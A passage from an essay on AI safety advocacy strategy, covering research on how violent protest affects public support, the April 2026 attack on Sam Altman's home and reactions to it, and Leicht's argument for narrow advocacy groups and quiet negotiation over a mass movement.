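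Violence appears to be much more damaging. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) happened to have a survey under way in Barcelona when riots broke out in 2016. They compared people interviewed before and after, and estimated that the riots cut support for the 15-M protest movement by 12 percentage points. Omar Wasow (2020) studied the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He used rainfall to estimate their effect, since rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, and found that the violence probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans.

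These results don't contradict one another, because moderates can gain by comparison while their cause loses support overall.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly had a manifesto listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Police soon arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

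PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment," and most prominent people in AI safety condemned it too. Many people on Instagram and Reddit joked about or praised it. Fear of extinction was not the only motive for violence that month. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS."

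Leicht argues that an attack like this gives opponents something to use against every AI safety organization. Transformer's article suggests the opposite lesson, that people who hear they are about to die need a peaceful way to act, and that political organizing provides one. It notes that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. No one has properly tested either claim.

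Nobody seems to have measured how the attack affected trust in PauseAI or in AI safety experts. Quinnipiac's poll results on whether AI does more harm than good hardly changed between March and September, so the attack probably had no large, lasting effect on opinion of AI itself. The attack also didn't make the subject too dangerous for politicians, since many elected leaders were calling for AI legislation by September.

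Organizations can separate themselves from extreme language if they act quickly. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording.

### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would prefer many narrow groups to one movement, with each group speaking for people who have a particular stake in AI, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Groups like this are harder to capture because their aims are narrow, and their mistakes do less damage to AI safety because the public doesn't associate the groups with it.

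None of them has to care about extinction, which is the obvious weakness. Encode does care about it, and helped sponsor California's SB 53. But a narrow group can also face questions about its backers. In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for evidence that Musk was backing it. Encode denied that he was.

Leicht's position shifted somewhat in 2026. In *Seductive Salience* (April), he argued that public attention makes AI policy more volatile, because it starts to depend on how people feel about the economy or the president. A coalition that agrees on little else can still block a bill, as in the 99 to 1 Senate vote, but it can't design a precise one. He would therefore keep rules for the most advanced AI out of public view and use the threat of a populist backlash to push companies to compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that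 elected officials deserve a chance to work on the problem before the next presidential election, when voters can judge the results.

In March he had cited the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, who attacked the data center bill within hours, as proof that there were no friendly moderates who could benefit from radical proposals. By the ChinaTalk interview, he thought that slowing data center construction could win a broad populist base and even some moderates, and that there could be "a good version" of a coordinated slowdown in AI development. He still opposed an indefinite pause and doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue.

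### Mixed strategies

If campaigners accept Leicht's point about blocking bills, they could save public support for a few important votes. But supporters drift away when nobody contacts them, and companies will ignore a threat they don't believe. Campaigners would still have to keep a mailing list, pay staff and give people a reason to stay, which is much of the work of building a movement. ControlAI, which has a mailing list and lobbyists, already comes close to this model.

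Another possibility is a broad coalition with a separate expert wing. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "supportive non-coordination," in which people work honestly on what they believe without pretending to share each other's politics. The coalition can repeat a simple demand for years while the experts revise the details, which answers Leicht's complaint about changing policies. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that the experts might gain from the contrast with the coalition. But the separation has to be real. If one donor pays for both wings, a reporter will eventually find out. The experts will also need to accept some deals that the coalition calls a betrayal.

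### What would change each side's mind

A vote in Congress could test both positions. Suppose that in 2027 congressional leaders offer lower electricity bills and protections for children in return for support for a bill that overrides state AI safety laws. If unions, parents' groups and opponents of data centers refuse because the deal does nothing about advanced AI, Leicht would have good reason to doubt that capture is inevitable. If they accept, McCoy and Sherman would have to question whether their coalition serves its purpose.

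Researchers could also interview people when they join over a data center, and again a year later, to learn whether they would oppose a candidate who wanted no limits on superintelligence. If almost none would, Sherman is wrong to hope that people who join over other issues will come to support such limits. Leicht should reconsider if quiet negotiation has produced no binding rules by the 2028 election, since his plan depends on companies preferring a compromise to a populist backlash. Supporters of a movement should reconsider if experts win such rules over the companies' opposition without public pressure.

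Finally, someone could poll the public's trust in AI safety experts now, then repeat the poll after the next disruptive protest. Both sides make confident claims about how radicals affect experts' reputations, and without the first poll, no one could use the next protest to tell which side is right.
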